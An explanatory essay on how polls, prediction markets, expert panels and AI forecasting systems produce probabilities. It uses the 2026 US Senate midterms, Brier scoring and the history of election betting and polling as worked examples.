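# How Capable AI Forecasters Could Change Polls, Prediction Markets and Expert Panels

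## How polls, markets and expert panels each arrive at a probability

The public usually learns how likely an event is, such as a candidate winning an election, interest rates rising or a war spreading, from opinion polls, prediction markets and expert panels. A pollster asks a sample of people what they think or intend. A prediction market is an exchange where traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert panel is a chosen group of people whose judgments an organiser collects and combines. Software companies have recently added AI forecasters, which are language models, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure, that return a probability for a stated future event. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blogger's survey of the field, the best of these systems and the best human forecasters were too close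 to tell apart by mid-2026.

This section compares the three methods on one question, whether the Democrats would control the US Senate after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. They did, with a net gain of four seats and a majority of at least 51–49, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Putting a probability on such a question requires a definition of "control". Under the rules of one betting contract, listed on the website Accrue, a party controls the Senate if it has more than half the voting members, or exactly half plus the vice presidency. With a Republican vice president, the Democrats therefore needed 51 seats. Forecasters use the word "resolution" for the point at which rules written in advance settle a question.

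### From a poll to odds

Pollsters ask people whether they plan to vote and for whom, not which party will control the Senate. Bettors put money on whoever they expect to win. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues, 2025) centres its comparison on this distinction. Two days before the election, *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026) reported a polling average with Democrats ahead by 51.4% to 43.2% in the national vote for Congress. The 51.4% is a share of people, not a probability of winning, and it covers the whole country, while control of the Senate depended on 35 separate state contests. Even a perfectly accurate poll in August would measure only opinion in August, and voters can change their minds by November.

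An election forecasting model is a statistical model that turns polls and other indicators into the chance of each result. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* describes the task as finding how often a party went on to win in the past when its polls looked the way they do now.

The midterm model from Silver Bulletin, the forecaster Nate Silver's site, averages the polls of each race, giving more weight to recent polls, large samples and pollsters with good records. It corrects for each firm's habitual lean towards one party and adjusts surveys of all registered voters to estimate how likely voters would have answered. Where a race has few polls, it also uses polling from states and districts with similar politics and demography. The model then adds "fundamentals", such as incumbency, fundraising and how the state has voted before, and ratings from professional race-watchers like the Cook Political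 Report. Those ratings make up about a sixth of the forecast in a congressional race that has polling.

Polls yield an expected margin, and turning it into a probability requires an estimate of how wrong it could be. Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points, with a margin of error of 5 points on that lead. A margin of error usually spans 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 2.6 points and the lead is about 1.2 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the candidate has an 88% chance of winning. If the margin of error is 10 points instead, because the election is far off or the polls are sparse, the same lead gives a 72% chance, even though no voter has changed sides.

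Polls that overstate Democratic support in Ohio probably overstate it in Iowa too, so multiplying the probabilities for separate races would give the wrong odds of controlling the Senate. Silver's model instead simulates the election 40,000 times. In each simulation, it draws a random national error, errors for states and demographic groups, and one for each race, then adds up the seats. A final figure of 82% for a Democratic Senate means that Democrats won control in roughly 32,800 of the simulations.

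People make more of the decisions in model-based forecasting than it may appear. Four days before the vote, *Nate Silver Makes Bold Senate Call Days Before Election* (Kimmins, 2026) reported that Silver had corrected his model's handling of Montana. The model had treated the independent Seth Bodnar as an ordinary third-party candidate, although a Bodnar win would in effect have given the Democrats another vote. After the correction, Silver's figure was 79%, with a revision to Alaska still to come that evening.

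Each poll requires new interviews, but pollsters mostly cover that cost. The modeller's main cost is skilled labour over many years (some of Silver's code dates from 2010). Readers can often see the headline number for free. FiftyPlusOne gets help from business partners and offers its estimates as a data feed.

### Reading a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the Democrats take the Senate and costs 76 cents. A trader who believes the chance is *q* expects to collect *q* dollars, so the expected gain from buying is *q* − 0.76. Anyone who believes the chance is above 76% expects to gain by buying, and anyone who believes it is below 76% expects to gain by selling. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down until the money on the two sides balances. This is why people read a price of 76 cents as a 76% chance. The exchanges encourage this reading by presenting their prices as chances.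 Kalshi, one of the two largest, told its customers during the campaign that Republicans' chances of keeping the Senate had fallen from over 80% to 49% in a year.

A market price only approximates a probability. A trader with a large account moves the price more than a better-informed trader with a small one. Fees, and the months a stake is tied up before the payout, reduce the profit from correcting small errors. Croucher found that on 1 November Kalshi had the Democrats at 69% and its rival Polymarket had them at 72%. In principle, a trader could have bought the Democrats for 69 cents on Kalshi and bet against them for about 28 cents on Polymarket, paying 97 cents for a guaranteed dollar. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Croucher that such gaps puzzled him, since currency traders would close them at once.

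A market price can reflect anything traders know or suspect, including polls, early-vote counts, gossip and sometimes inside information. Traders do the research at their own expense, hoping to profit, and their trades produce a single number that is available at any hour. Onlookers can see it for free because the winners' profits come from the losing traders. By the start of November, traders had exchanged more than $1.4 billion on the midterms.

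Markets and models also draw on each other. Decision Desk HQ's *2026 Forecast Methodology* lists market information as one of its model's three inputs, along with polls and fundamentals, and traders watch the polls.

### Asking a panel, or a machine

The organiser of an expert panel writes the question and chooses the members. Each member studies the question and gives a probability, sometimes after discussion. The organiser then combines the answers, often by taking the median, which is the middle value when they are sorted. If five members give 55%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 99%, the median is 75%. It would still be 75% if the highest answer were 81%, so one extreme answer cannot move the result far.

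The best-known panels consist of superforecasters, people picked for consistently high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The company Good Judgment sells their forecasts to subscribers. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the panel's probabilities for sixteen individual races but not for control of the Senate. On the eve of the vote, the superforecasters gave the Democrat in Iowa, Josh Turek, a 52% chance, against 43% on Polymarket, and Turek won. Metaculus, where the crowd of forecasters is open, covered control of both chambers in *Which party will control the US Congress following the 2026 midterm elections?* At one point before the election, 145 forecasters there gave Democrats a 36.7% chance of winning both chambers and a 1% chance of winning only the Senate, which adds up to just under 38% for a Democratic Senate.

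Expert panels are slow and expensive. According to Astral Codex Ten, a commissioned superforecaster study of a single question can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The same essay describes asking FutureSearch's AI forecaster how likely it is that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The system returned 7% in five minutes, at a cost of $8, and cited 212 sources. A competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%.

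*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026) describes a cruder test on the Senate race. Wheeler told ten general-purpose chatbots to consult the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own model, then name a winner. All ten named the Democrats. Without the polls, six of the ten had the Republicans keeping the Senate. The chatbots gave no probabilities and followed no forecasting procedure, so the test is little evidence of their accuracy. But the results suggest that the $8 may not be the full cost, because a machine's answer on an election may rely on interviews and bets that other people paid for.

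### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

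The squaring is there for a reason: it makes honesty the best policy. Let a forecaster believe the chance is *q* but announce *p*. The score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster announces. The first is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating their true belief. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they announce 70% and 0.25 if they announce 90%. Scoring by the unsquared gap would reward exaggeration, because the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 70% but only 0.30 for announcing 100%.

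On a single question, though, a Brier score (lower is better) mostly reflects how confident the forecaster was in the side that won. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, scored the final forecasts of a Democratic Senate win: 0.032 for Silver Bulletin at 82%, 0.043 for Morris's own FiftyPlusOne at 79%, 0.056 for Polymarket at 76% and 0.060 for Kalshi at 75.5%. If the Republicans had kept the Senate, the order would have reversed, with Silver Bulletin worst at 0.67. Morris adds that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on Senate control on each of the last 95 days, but all 95 comparisons depend on the result of one election.

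More questions make a better test. Over its sixteen races, Good Judgment reported an average score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, or 0.108 and 0.130 if the uncalled Alaska race went to the Republican. Because the races shared one national mood, they provide less evidence than sixteen unrelated events would. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets were no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign but were better close to Election Day, when the polls were out of date.

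A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. A single result can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Good Judgment's panel gave Annie Andrews a 30% chance in South Carolina and Andrews won, but about three in ten of the events a calibrated panel puts at 30% should happen.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing safe seats from hopeless ones. Suppose Democrats win 50 of 100 races. A forecaster who gives the Democrat a 50% chance in every race is perfectly calibrated, because half of them win. Another forecaster gives the Democrat 90% in fifty races, of which Democrats win 45, and 10% in the other fifty, of which they win 5. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but far more useful, and has a Brier score of 0.09 against the first's 0.25, where lower is better. Morris writes that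 perfect calibration would earn a score of 0, which is a common mistake. A forecaster scores 0 only by giving 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything that does not.

### What people want from public odds

A public source of odds can provide accuracy, which scores measure, and a common number that people can argue from. Two people who disagree about the Senate can both start from 76% and explain why it is too high or too low, and a newspaper or a business can plan around it. For that purpose, it matters more that everyone looks at the same figure than that the figure is exactly right. Election models do not reliably supply a common figure. In early October, Political Wire's *Forecasters Favor Democrats to Win House and Senate* (2026) listed three models that gave the Democrats 71%, 72% and 54%.

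The third service is accountability: a person or firm puts their name to the number, can explain it, and loses something if it proves careless. When the handling of Montana was wrong, Silver was there to fix it and answer questions. A market price is a better common number than any one modeller's figure, but no one person or firm is responsible for it. A new source can improve on one of the three services without improving the others.

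They matter most on contested questions, where informed people disagree and some have a stake in what the public believes. The 2026 Senate elections were an example. Weeks before the vote, Scott (2026) reported in *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* that most of the political scientists forecasting for an academic journal expected a narrow Republican victory. Candidates and donors cared what voters thought the odds were, and Croucher reports that Kalshi suspended six candidates for betting on their own races.

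Which source a person consults makes no difference on an uncontested matter such as the time of tomorrow's high tide, but on the Senate it could mean seeing a probability of about 50% or one of 82% on the same day. Few people compare sources, and the result comes too late to show which one to trust for that election. The source people reach by default therefore largely determines their initial opinion, which also makes it the most valuable source to corrupt. In October 2026 a self-described pollster called Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing surveys that had already appeared in polling trackers and news reports. AI products are becoming a default source. About one in seven US voters used AI to get election information in 2024, according to a survey cited in Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, and the share has been rising since.

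## How betting odds, polls and expert judgment have displaced one another since 1868

The main source of election forecasts in the United States has changed several times since the Civil War. Newspaper readers relied on betting odds until the 1930s and then on polls for about seventy years. Statistical models have shared that role with polls since 2008, and large betting exchanges have regained part of it since 2024. A new source can displace an old one because it is more accurate, costs less, benefits from a change in the law or is easier for newspapers to print, though accuracy has been the deciding factor less often than one might expect.

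### Odds in the newspapers, 1868–1940

Between 1868 and 1940, Americans bet on presidential elections in large, organised markets centred on New York. *Historical Presidential Betting Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2004) reconstructs those markets from several thousand newspaper articles. Bettors met in hotels, brokers' offices and on the Curb, an outdoor market near Wall Street for shares that the New York Stock Exchange did not list. A "betting commissioner" matched two people who disagreed, held both stakes until the result was known and kept 5% of the winnings. Through October of an election year, the New York papers printed the odds almost daily.

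Odds convert easily into a probability. A bettor who stakes $10 to win $7 breaks even if the candidate wins 10 times in 17, so odds of 10 to 7 imply a chance of about 59%. Readers in the 1890s therefore had a number much like the one Kalshi and Polymarket display now.

Bettors wagered over $165 million in 2002 dollars, roughly $300 million today, on the 1916 election between Woodrow Wilson and Charles Evans Hughes, according to an earlier abstract of the study reprinted in Good Authority's *Political Markets, 1868-1940* (2008). At times, election betting on Wall Street exceeded trading in securities.

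Betting odds had a good record over the fifteen elections from 1884 to 1940, with the mid-October favourite winning eleven. In 1884, 1888 and 1892 both the odds and the votes were close to even. The only clear favourite to lose was Hughes, in the year of the heaviest betting. Some of the eleven wins were landslides that were easy to predict, so the total somewhat overstates the market's skill. But the odds were also quite accurate for individual states, which are harder to predict.

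Political parties and newspapers tried to manipulate the odds, because a candidate who looks beaten has trouble raising money and getting supporters to the polls. Rhode and Strumpf nonetheless judged the market fairly efficient. When a party pushes the odds beyond what other bettors believe, those bettors can profit by betting the other way, which pushes the odds back as long as enough people with money are watching.

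New York's constitution barred anyone with a bet on an election from voting in it, but election betting still flourished for decades.

### The *Literary Digest*, Gallup and the end of the old markets

Magazines and newspapers of the period also ran straw polls, which counted the preferences of whoever answered. The *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, ran the best-known one, which correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. In 1936 the *Digest* mailed about 10 million ballots, mostly to people on lists of telephone subscribers and car owners, and got about 2.4 million back. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 57% preferred the Republican, Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won the election with more than 60% of the vote.

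The *Digest* was wrong partly because telephone and car owners were richer than other voters, which is the usual explanation, and partly because Landon's supporters were more likely to return their ballots. The political scientist Peverill Squire found evidence of the second cause in 1988, using a 1937 survey that had asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. He concluded that if everyone who received a ballot had answered, the *Digest* would at least have named the right winner.

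George Gallup interviewed far fewer people, about 50,000, and chose them to match the electorate's mix of incomes, ages and regions. He predicted that Roosevelt would win about 56% of the vote. In July, using a sample of 3,000, he had also predicted in print that the *Digest* would show Landon ahead by about 56 to 44. The *Digest* closed within two years, and Gallup's method became standard.

Gallup was more accurate than the straw poll, but he did not beat the bettors, who also had Roosevelt as the favourite, and his figure for Roosevelt was about five points too low. Yet the betting markets faded after 1936. Rhode and Strumpf attribute this mainly to the rise of scientific polls and the growing availability of other forms of gambling. New York, for example, legalised betting pools at racetracks in 1939.

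Neither cause depends on polls giving better forecasts. Gallup sold his results to newspapers as a syndicated column and promised a refund if he called the 1936 election wrong. Polls could supply a story every week, on relief spending or the risk of war as well as the presidency, and could break the answers down by region and income. Betting odds gave editors one number for a few weeks before each presidential election, and printing them advertised a legally dubious trade. The fit between polls and newspapers probably mattered most.

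### Do prices add anything to polls?

A direct test came much later, when *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) collected betting prices from the eve of 30 presidential elections. Fourteen of these, from 1880 to 1932, came before scientific polling. The other sixteen ran from 1936 to 2008, leaving out 1964, 1968 and 1972, for which no prices survive. The later prices came from what was left of the Curb market, then from London bookmakers and finally from online exchanges.

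A price is a probability and a vote is a percentage, and the two do not rise in step. Moving from 50% to 55% of the vote turns a coin flip into a near-certainty, while moving from 60% to 65% changes the odds hardly at all. The study therefore converts each price *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A price of 50 cents becomes 0, 76 cents becomes 1.15 and 89 cents becomes 2.09. On this scale the relation to the vote is close to a straight line. For the years before polling, the best-fitting line is

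Democratic share of the two-party vote = 51.09 + 4.75 × log-odds of a Democratic win.

A Democrat priced at 76 cents on election eve could thus expect about 56.6% of the vote. The table shows the root mean squared error (the usual size of the miss) for predictions based on prices and for the average of each campaign's final polls.

| Predictor | Elections | Correlation with the vote | Typical miss, in points |
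|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, 1880–1932 | 14 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Prices, 1936–2008 | 16 | 0.65 | 4.36 |
| Final polls, 1936–2008 | 19 | 0.91 | 2.72 |
| Prices, 1952–2008 | 12 | 0.88 | 2.30 |
| Final polls, 1952–2008 | 15 | 0.97 | 1.39 |

Bettors without polls forecast elections about as well as pollsters later did, and much better than later bettors who had polls. The early bettors were not just assuming a repeat of the previous election, because adding its result to the equation did not help explain the prices. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that many people bet on the candidate they favored, which let more dispassionate bettors profit, and that these bettors understood the politics of the day. When polls arrived, trading in the markets fell and the remaining traders relied on the polls. From 1936 to 2008, prices correlated more strongly with the polls (0.86) than with the vote.

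The study then put prices and polls into one equation and found that prices did not improve a prediction that already used the polls. For 1936–2008 the coefficient on the price was −1.54, with a standard error of 0.77. A Democrat with a higher price than the polls warranted did, if anything, slightly worse than the polls implied. Pollsters improved their methods after 1948, and from 1952 on the coefficient was practically zero, at 0.11, but with only twelve elections its standard error was 0.64. On the best estimate, raising a price from 50 to 76 cents would add about 0.1 points to the predicted vote, but the data cannot rule out a gain of 1.5 points.

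The test also puts markets at a disadvantage, as Erikson and Wlezien acknowledge, because by the last week of a presidential campaign dozens of polls have already captured most of what anyone can know. A market might still help in June, when traders can anticipate how a campaign will unfold, or in a contest that no one has polled. They had too few early prices to find out.

In 1948 the polls, the betting odds and the experts were all wrong. Gallup's final poll had the Republican, Thomas Dewey, five points ahead of Harry Truman, partly because the interviewers stopped well before Election Day. Bettors priced Dewey at 89 cents. *Newsweek* asked fifty political writers who would win, and all fifty named Dewey. Truman won by more than four points. The odds and the experts repeated the polls' mistake because bettors and writers had both been reading the polls. Newspapers kept buying polls afterwards,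 and no independent source had a better recent record.

### Experts under test

Unlike the fifty writers, experts on politics and economics seldom made predictions that could turn out wrong, and for most of the twentieth century no one knew how accurate they were. The psychologist Philip Tetlock started collecting their forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease or no change, and the experts gave each outcome a probability. By 2003 he had collected more than 82,000 probabilities.

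On average, the experts did about as well as assigning equal chances to all three outcomes, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists forecasting in their own field were hardly better than well-read outsiders. How people reasoned mattered more than their credentials, and those who drew on many partial explanations beat those who fitted everything to one large idea. The experts whom journalists quoted most were also the most overconfident. Bold predictions from famous people suit newspapers and talk shows, and the study had no visible effect on how often they carried them.

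Tetlock's later work changed what "expert" meant. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, opened a four-year forecasting tournament with five university-based teams. The organisers wrote questions with fixed deadlines and clear rules for deciding the answer, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date. Each team submitted a probability for every open question every day, and IARPA compared the accuracy of these forecasts with that of a control group's unweighted average.

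The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups, with or without an hour of training in probability. The training alone improved scores by about 10%. After the first year, the project took the top 2% or so of its 2,800 forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that this group had scored 0.25 that year, against 0.37 for everyone else, where lower is better. The tournament added the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score used for the Senate forecasts. On the Senate scale, the scores are about 0.125 and 0.185.

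The superforecasters' lead grew the next year, whereas a group that had reached the top 2% by luck alone would have fallen back to the average. About 70% of them stayed in the top group from one year to the next, which suggests a good deal of skill and some luck. The Good Judgment Project beat the control group by so much that IARPA dropped the rival teams after two years.

The project also ran one of the few randomised comparisons between a panel and a market. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) describes the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events by trading in a market or by stating probabilities, alone or in a team. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. The average became more accurate than the prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to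 people with good records, then adjusted the result away from 50% because it was too close to it. Team forecasts combined in this way beat the market, most clearly in the early months of long questions. The traders competed for a ranking and had no money at stake, so the result may not carry over to an exchange with billions of dollars in it.

In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Good Judgment found that its superforecasters were more accurate than the real-money exchange Polymarket on central bank decisions, counting every day on which both had a forecast. Good Judgment chose the subject and did the grading itself, and it had already advertised wins over the futures market on interest-rate decisions.

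Superforecasters thus have the best claim to being the most accurate source, but they never became the public's default. Their forecasts cost money and arrive slowly, and most go to paying subscribers, whereas a newspaper could print a Gallup poll or a betting price the next morning.

### The law lets markets back in, and models give odds away

Election betting returned to the United States in 1988, when the University of Iowa opened a small exchange as a teaching exercise. Students and others could trade on that year's presidential vote on the exchange, later called the Iowa Electronic Markets. The CFTC, the federal regulator of futures trading, later tolerated it as long as stakes stayed at $500 or less. Its best-known contract paid in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote, so a contract on Barack Obama paid 54 cents in 2008.

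The Iowa researchers compared these prices with 964 polls over five elections and found that the price was closer to the final result 74% of the time. Many economists took this as proof that markets beat polls. Erikson and Wlezien object that the comparison treats polls as forecasts, which they are not. Early poll leads usually shrink, so in earlier work they had discounted each poll according to how much such leads had shrunk in the past. The discounted polls beat the Iowa prices more often than not, and a trader could have made money in the Iowa market by relying on them alone.

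Larger markets met legal and public opposition. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency planned an exchange for trading on events in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Intrade, an Irish site whose prices American journalists quoted in 2008 and 2012, shut out US customers after the CFTC sued it, and the site closed in 2013. According to Asterisk (2026), Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts all experimented with smaller internal markets, with mixed success. Few people bet in them, which tends to make a market less accurate.

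Poll-based models filled the gap in the meantime. Political scientists had published election equations since the 1970s, but these mostly predicted the national vote once, months ahead, from the state of the economy. In 2008 Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight combined polls state by state, updated its odds throughout the campaign and correctly predicted the winner in 49 of the 50 states. The *New York Times* hosted the site from 2010, and on the day before the 2012 election about a fifth of visits to the newspaper's website included a stop there. The site gave readers the odds they wanted, free and updated daily, using polls that others had already paid for.

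Accuracy was again a weaker reason for the change than it seemed. Most of the 49 states were never in doubt, and in 2016 several models gave Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance, while FiveThirtyEight gave her 71%. Bettors put her chance above 80%, within the range of the models, so they did not correct the overconfident ones.

The CFTC had barred Kalshi, an exchange it regulates, from offering contracts on control of Congress. Kalshi sued and won in 2024, and trading opened that October, a month before the election. Polymarket, then closed to US users, took even more bets from abroad. On the eve of the vote its traders gave Donald Trump about a 60% chance of winning, while Silver's model and most others were close to 50%. Trump won, and the exchanges' credibility surged, according to Fortune (2026).

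One result can justify only a small change of opinion. Suppose a reader had thought 60% and 50% equally likely to be the right probability of a Trump win. His victory is 1.2 times as likely under the first as under the second, so the reader's confidence in the market's figure of 60% should rise from even odds to about 55%. The market's best-known trader that year, a Frenchman who won tens of millions of dollars on Trump, had commissioned his own surveys asking people how they thought their neighbours would vote, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The market's apparent victory over the polls was therefore partly due to unpublished polling.

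US law on election betting remains unsettled. More than half of states prohibit it in at least some circumstances, according to Pew Research Center's *More than half of states restrict betting on elections*, but the exchanges argue in court that federal rules override state rules.

### November 2026: every source on the same races

Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counts $2.7 billion of trading on that year's US elections, including about $1.9 billion on Congress and $640 million on governorships. The 2024 elections had drawn $8.5 billion, nearly all of it on the presidency, and traders had already traded $3.1 billion on the 2028 race. Volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so these sums overstate the money at risk and are not directly comparable with the stakes of 1916.

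The exchanges, the modellers and the superforecasters all claimed success, and almost every score in circulation came from someone with a product to sell. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, posted a long account of his industry's part in forecasting the result. Nate Silver publicly disputed it, according to *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit* (Boniello, 2026).

In grading by Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne, the two leading models and the two exchanges had Brier scores between 0.03 and 0.06 on control of the Senate, with the models slightly ahead. Three other forecasters scored between 0.13 and 0.23, including *The Economist*, which had rated the Senate a coin flip. On the House, FiftyPlusOne scored 0.0003, Polymarket 0.003, Kalshi 0.004 and the worst forecaster, Decision Desk HQ, 0.026. All of them had heavily favoured the Democrats, who won easily.

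By the same arithmetic as for 2024, a Democratic Senate is 1.08 times as likely under Silver Bulletin's 82% forecast as under Polymarket's 76%. A reader who gave the two forecasts equal weight beforehand should therefore move from 50% to 52% in favour of Silver Bulletin's. If the same reader compared Silver Bulletin's forecast with *The Economist*'s 50%, they would move to about 62%. The Senate result is mild evidence against *The Economist*'s forecast and almost no evidence about whether the leading models beat the markets.

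Individual races provide more evidence. The *New York Times* analysis quoted by Political Wire found that the markets outperformed poll-based forecasts only near Election Day, and the newspaper had no forecast of its own in the comparison. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that the *Times* scored individual races but not control of the two chambers. Morris has a stake in the result because his model was the most accurate over the whole campaign, but he acknowledges that the markets beat it on individual races in the final days.

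That late advantage seems at odds with Erikson and Wlezien's finding that election-eve prices add nothing to polls, but the two studies looked at different kinds of contest. Dozens of polls cover the last week of a presidential campaign, whereas a House district may have had one poll in September, so a trader who knows the district or watches the early-vote returns can add information the polls lack. A study of state races in 2008 by David Rothschild, which Erikson and Wlezien cite, also found strong support for market prices after correcting their biases. Erikson and Wlezien had themselves expected markets to improve as the money in them grew.

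Good Judgment's reported lead over Polymarket on sixteen Senate races was calculated on the assumption that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win Alaska. The Associated Press called the race for her on 17 November (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), and the completed count gave her 50.2% of first choices (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*). The scores of 0.086 for Good Judgment's superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket therefore remain unchanged.

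The superforecasters' lead is small, however. The average gap of 0.015 across sixteen races adds up to 0.24, and about 0.09 of that came from Iowa, where Good Judgment narrowly favoured the Democrat and Polymarket did not. If the Democrat had lost there, the average gap would have shrunk to about 0.004. Most of the rest came from Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina, where the panel was also more confident in the Democrat than the market was, and the Democrat won. The same tendency would have worsened the panel's score in a year when the national swing favoured Republicans.

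The superforecaster panel did better in Kansas. On 26 October it put the Democrat's chance of winning at 52%, while Polymarket had it at 38%. A week later the market had risen to 53%, and he won.

Kalshi and Polymarket each advertised that their favourites had won 98% of races. Most American elections are not close, so including them makes a high success rate easy to reach. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) cites an analysis by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that split Kalshi's races by whether anyone had polled them. The favourite won 99% of the 344 races without polls and 89% of the 210 with polls, or about 95% overall. The 89% figure is more informative because pollsters focus on races whose result is in doubt. But it counts a favourite priced at 51 cents the same as one priced at 99, so it cannot show whether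 the prices were calibrated.

Some journalists compare markets with polls in the same loose way. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) found that markets had largely outperformed late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. But a poll that shows a candidate two points behind four days before the election is a measurement with an error of several points, and counting it as wrong if the candidate wins treats it as a forecast.

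The markets also missed badly that year. In August, Kalshi's traders gave a 95% chance to a candidate who then lost a Wisconsin primary. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* on similar upsets in Brazil and Serbia. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara defended the exchange by saying that "5% is not 0%". This is correct, but it would excuse any single miss. Distinguishing bad luck from overconfidence requires knowing what share of all candidates priced near 95% lost, which lists of famous upsets don't show.

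### What survives as an input

A forecasting source that loses its place in the headlines often becomes an input to its successor. Silver's model uses race-watchers' ratings, Decision Desk HQ's uses market information, and some traders pay for their own polls. For *Our Final Calls for the 2026 Midterms* (2026), the small website Election Tracker Live averaged race ratings, polls and market prices for every race. Its editors overrode the formula's very slight Republican lean in Kansas and Iowa, and the Democrats won both. An AI forecaster that searches the web can draw on all of these sources at once.

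The pattern has exceptions. Gallup took nothing from the bookmakers, and no reputable later method built on the *Digest*'s practice of counting whoever replied. A source can also decline while it is still used as an input. The betting markets lasted for more than twenty years after 1936, but with fewer traders and less money. Their prices then added little to what the polls already showed, which is why a bet on Dewey cost 89 cents.

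The sources also depend on one another unequally. Bettors managed without polls in 1896, whereas a poll-based model without polls has only fundamentals and expert ratings left. Even the "synthetic polls" sold in 2026, in which a language model answers in place of respondents, have to be checked against surveys of real people. In September 2026, Yglesias (2026) argued in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* that the markets seemed to add little to the polls, but he kept consulting the markets because he could learn the conventional wisdom from their prices. Many readers may want odds for the same reason, and a price can meet that need even when it contains no new information.

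## How an AI forecaster works and how accurate it is

In 2026 the best AI forecasters caught up with the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments. These systems run on the same language models as ordinary chatbots, but engineers add a procedure that gathers evidence, repeats the forecast several times and adjusts the result for a known bias. Much of the systems' accuracy comes from this procedure.

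### From a question to a probability

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public account of such a procedure in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on the system they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines a similar design used by the company Cassi AI, whose system led the main public ranking in July 2026.

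Forecasting begins with wording the question. Someone who wonders whether a project to end the common cold will succeed has to decide what success means and by when. Astral Codex Ten asked whether respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and the human superforecaster still found the wording ambiguous, so she answered with a range. Bridgewater's system has no step for rewriting a question, so someone has to give it a clear one.

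The system then gathers evidence. In Cassi's pipeline, a language model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. For a question on whether a central bank will cut rates in March, the queries might cover the latest inflation figures, recent speeches by the bank's governors and how often the bank has cut rates in similar conditions. The pipeline then discards results that are off-topic or out of date. Bridgewater uses agents, which are language models that can act on their own. Each agent runs a search and reads the results before choosing its next search.

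Alur and colleagues tested how much web search helped their forecasting system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of such systems. Without search, the system had a Brier score of 0.1230 (lower is better). It scored 0.1174 when the model had to write three queries before seeing any results, and 0.1140 when it could choose each query after seeing the previous results. With a poorer search service, queries written in advance hardly helped. This may explain why earlier researchers concluded that searching the web does not improve forecasts.

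Separate runs of the same system on the same question can give quite different answers. One run may miss an important article, and another may start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened). Bridgewater therefore runs ten agents independently. Suppose two runs give 40% and 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If the event does not happen, the two runs average 0.40 and the 60% forecast scores 0.36. Averaging the forecasts lowers the score by 0.04 either way, and in general by the variance of the forecasts. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that all ten runs share.

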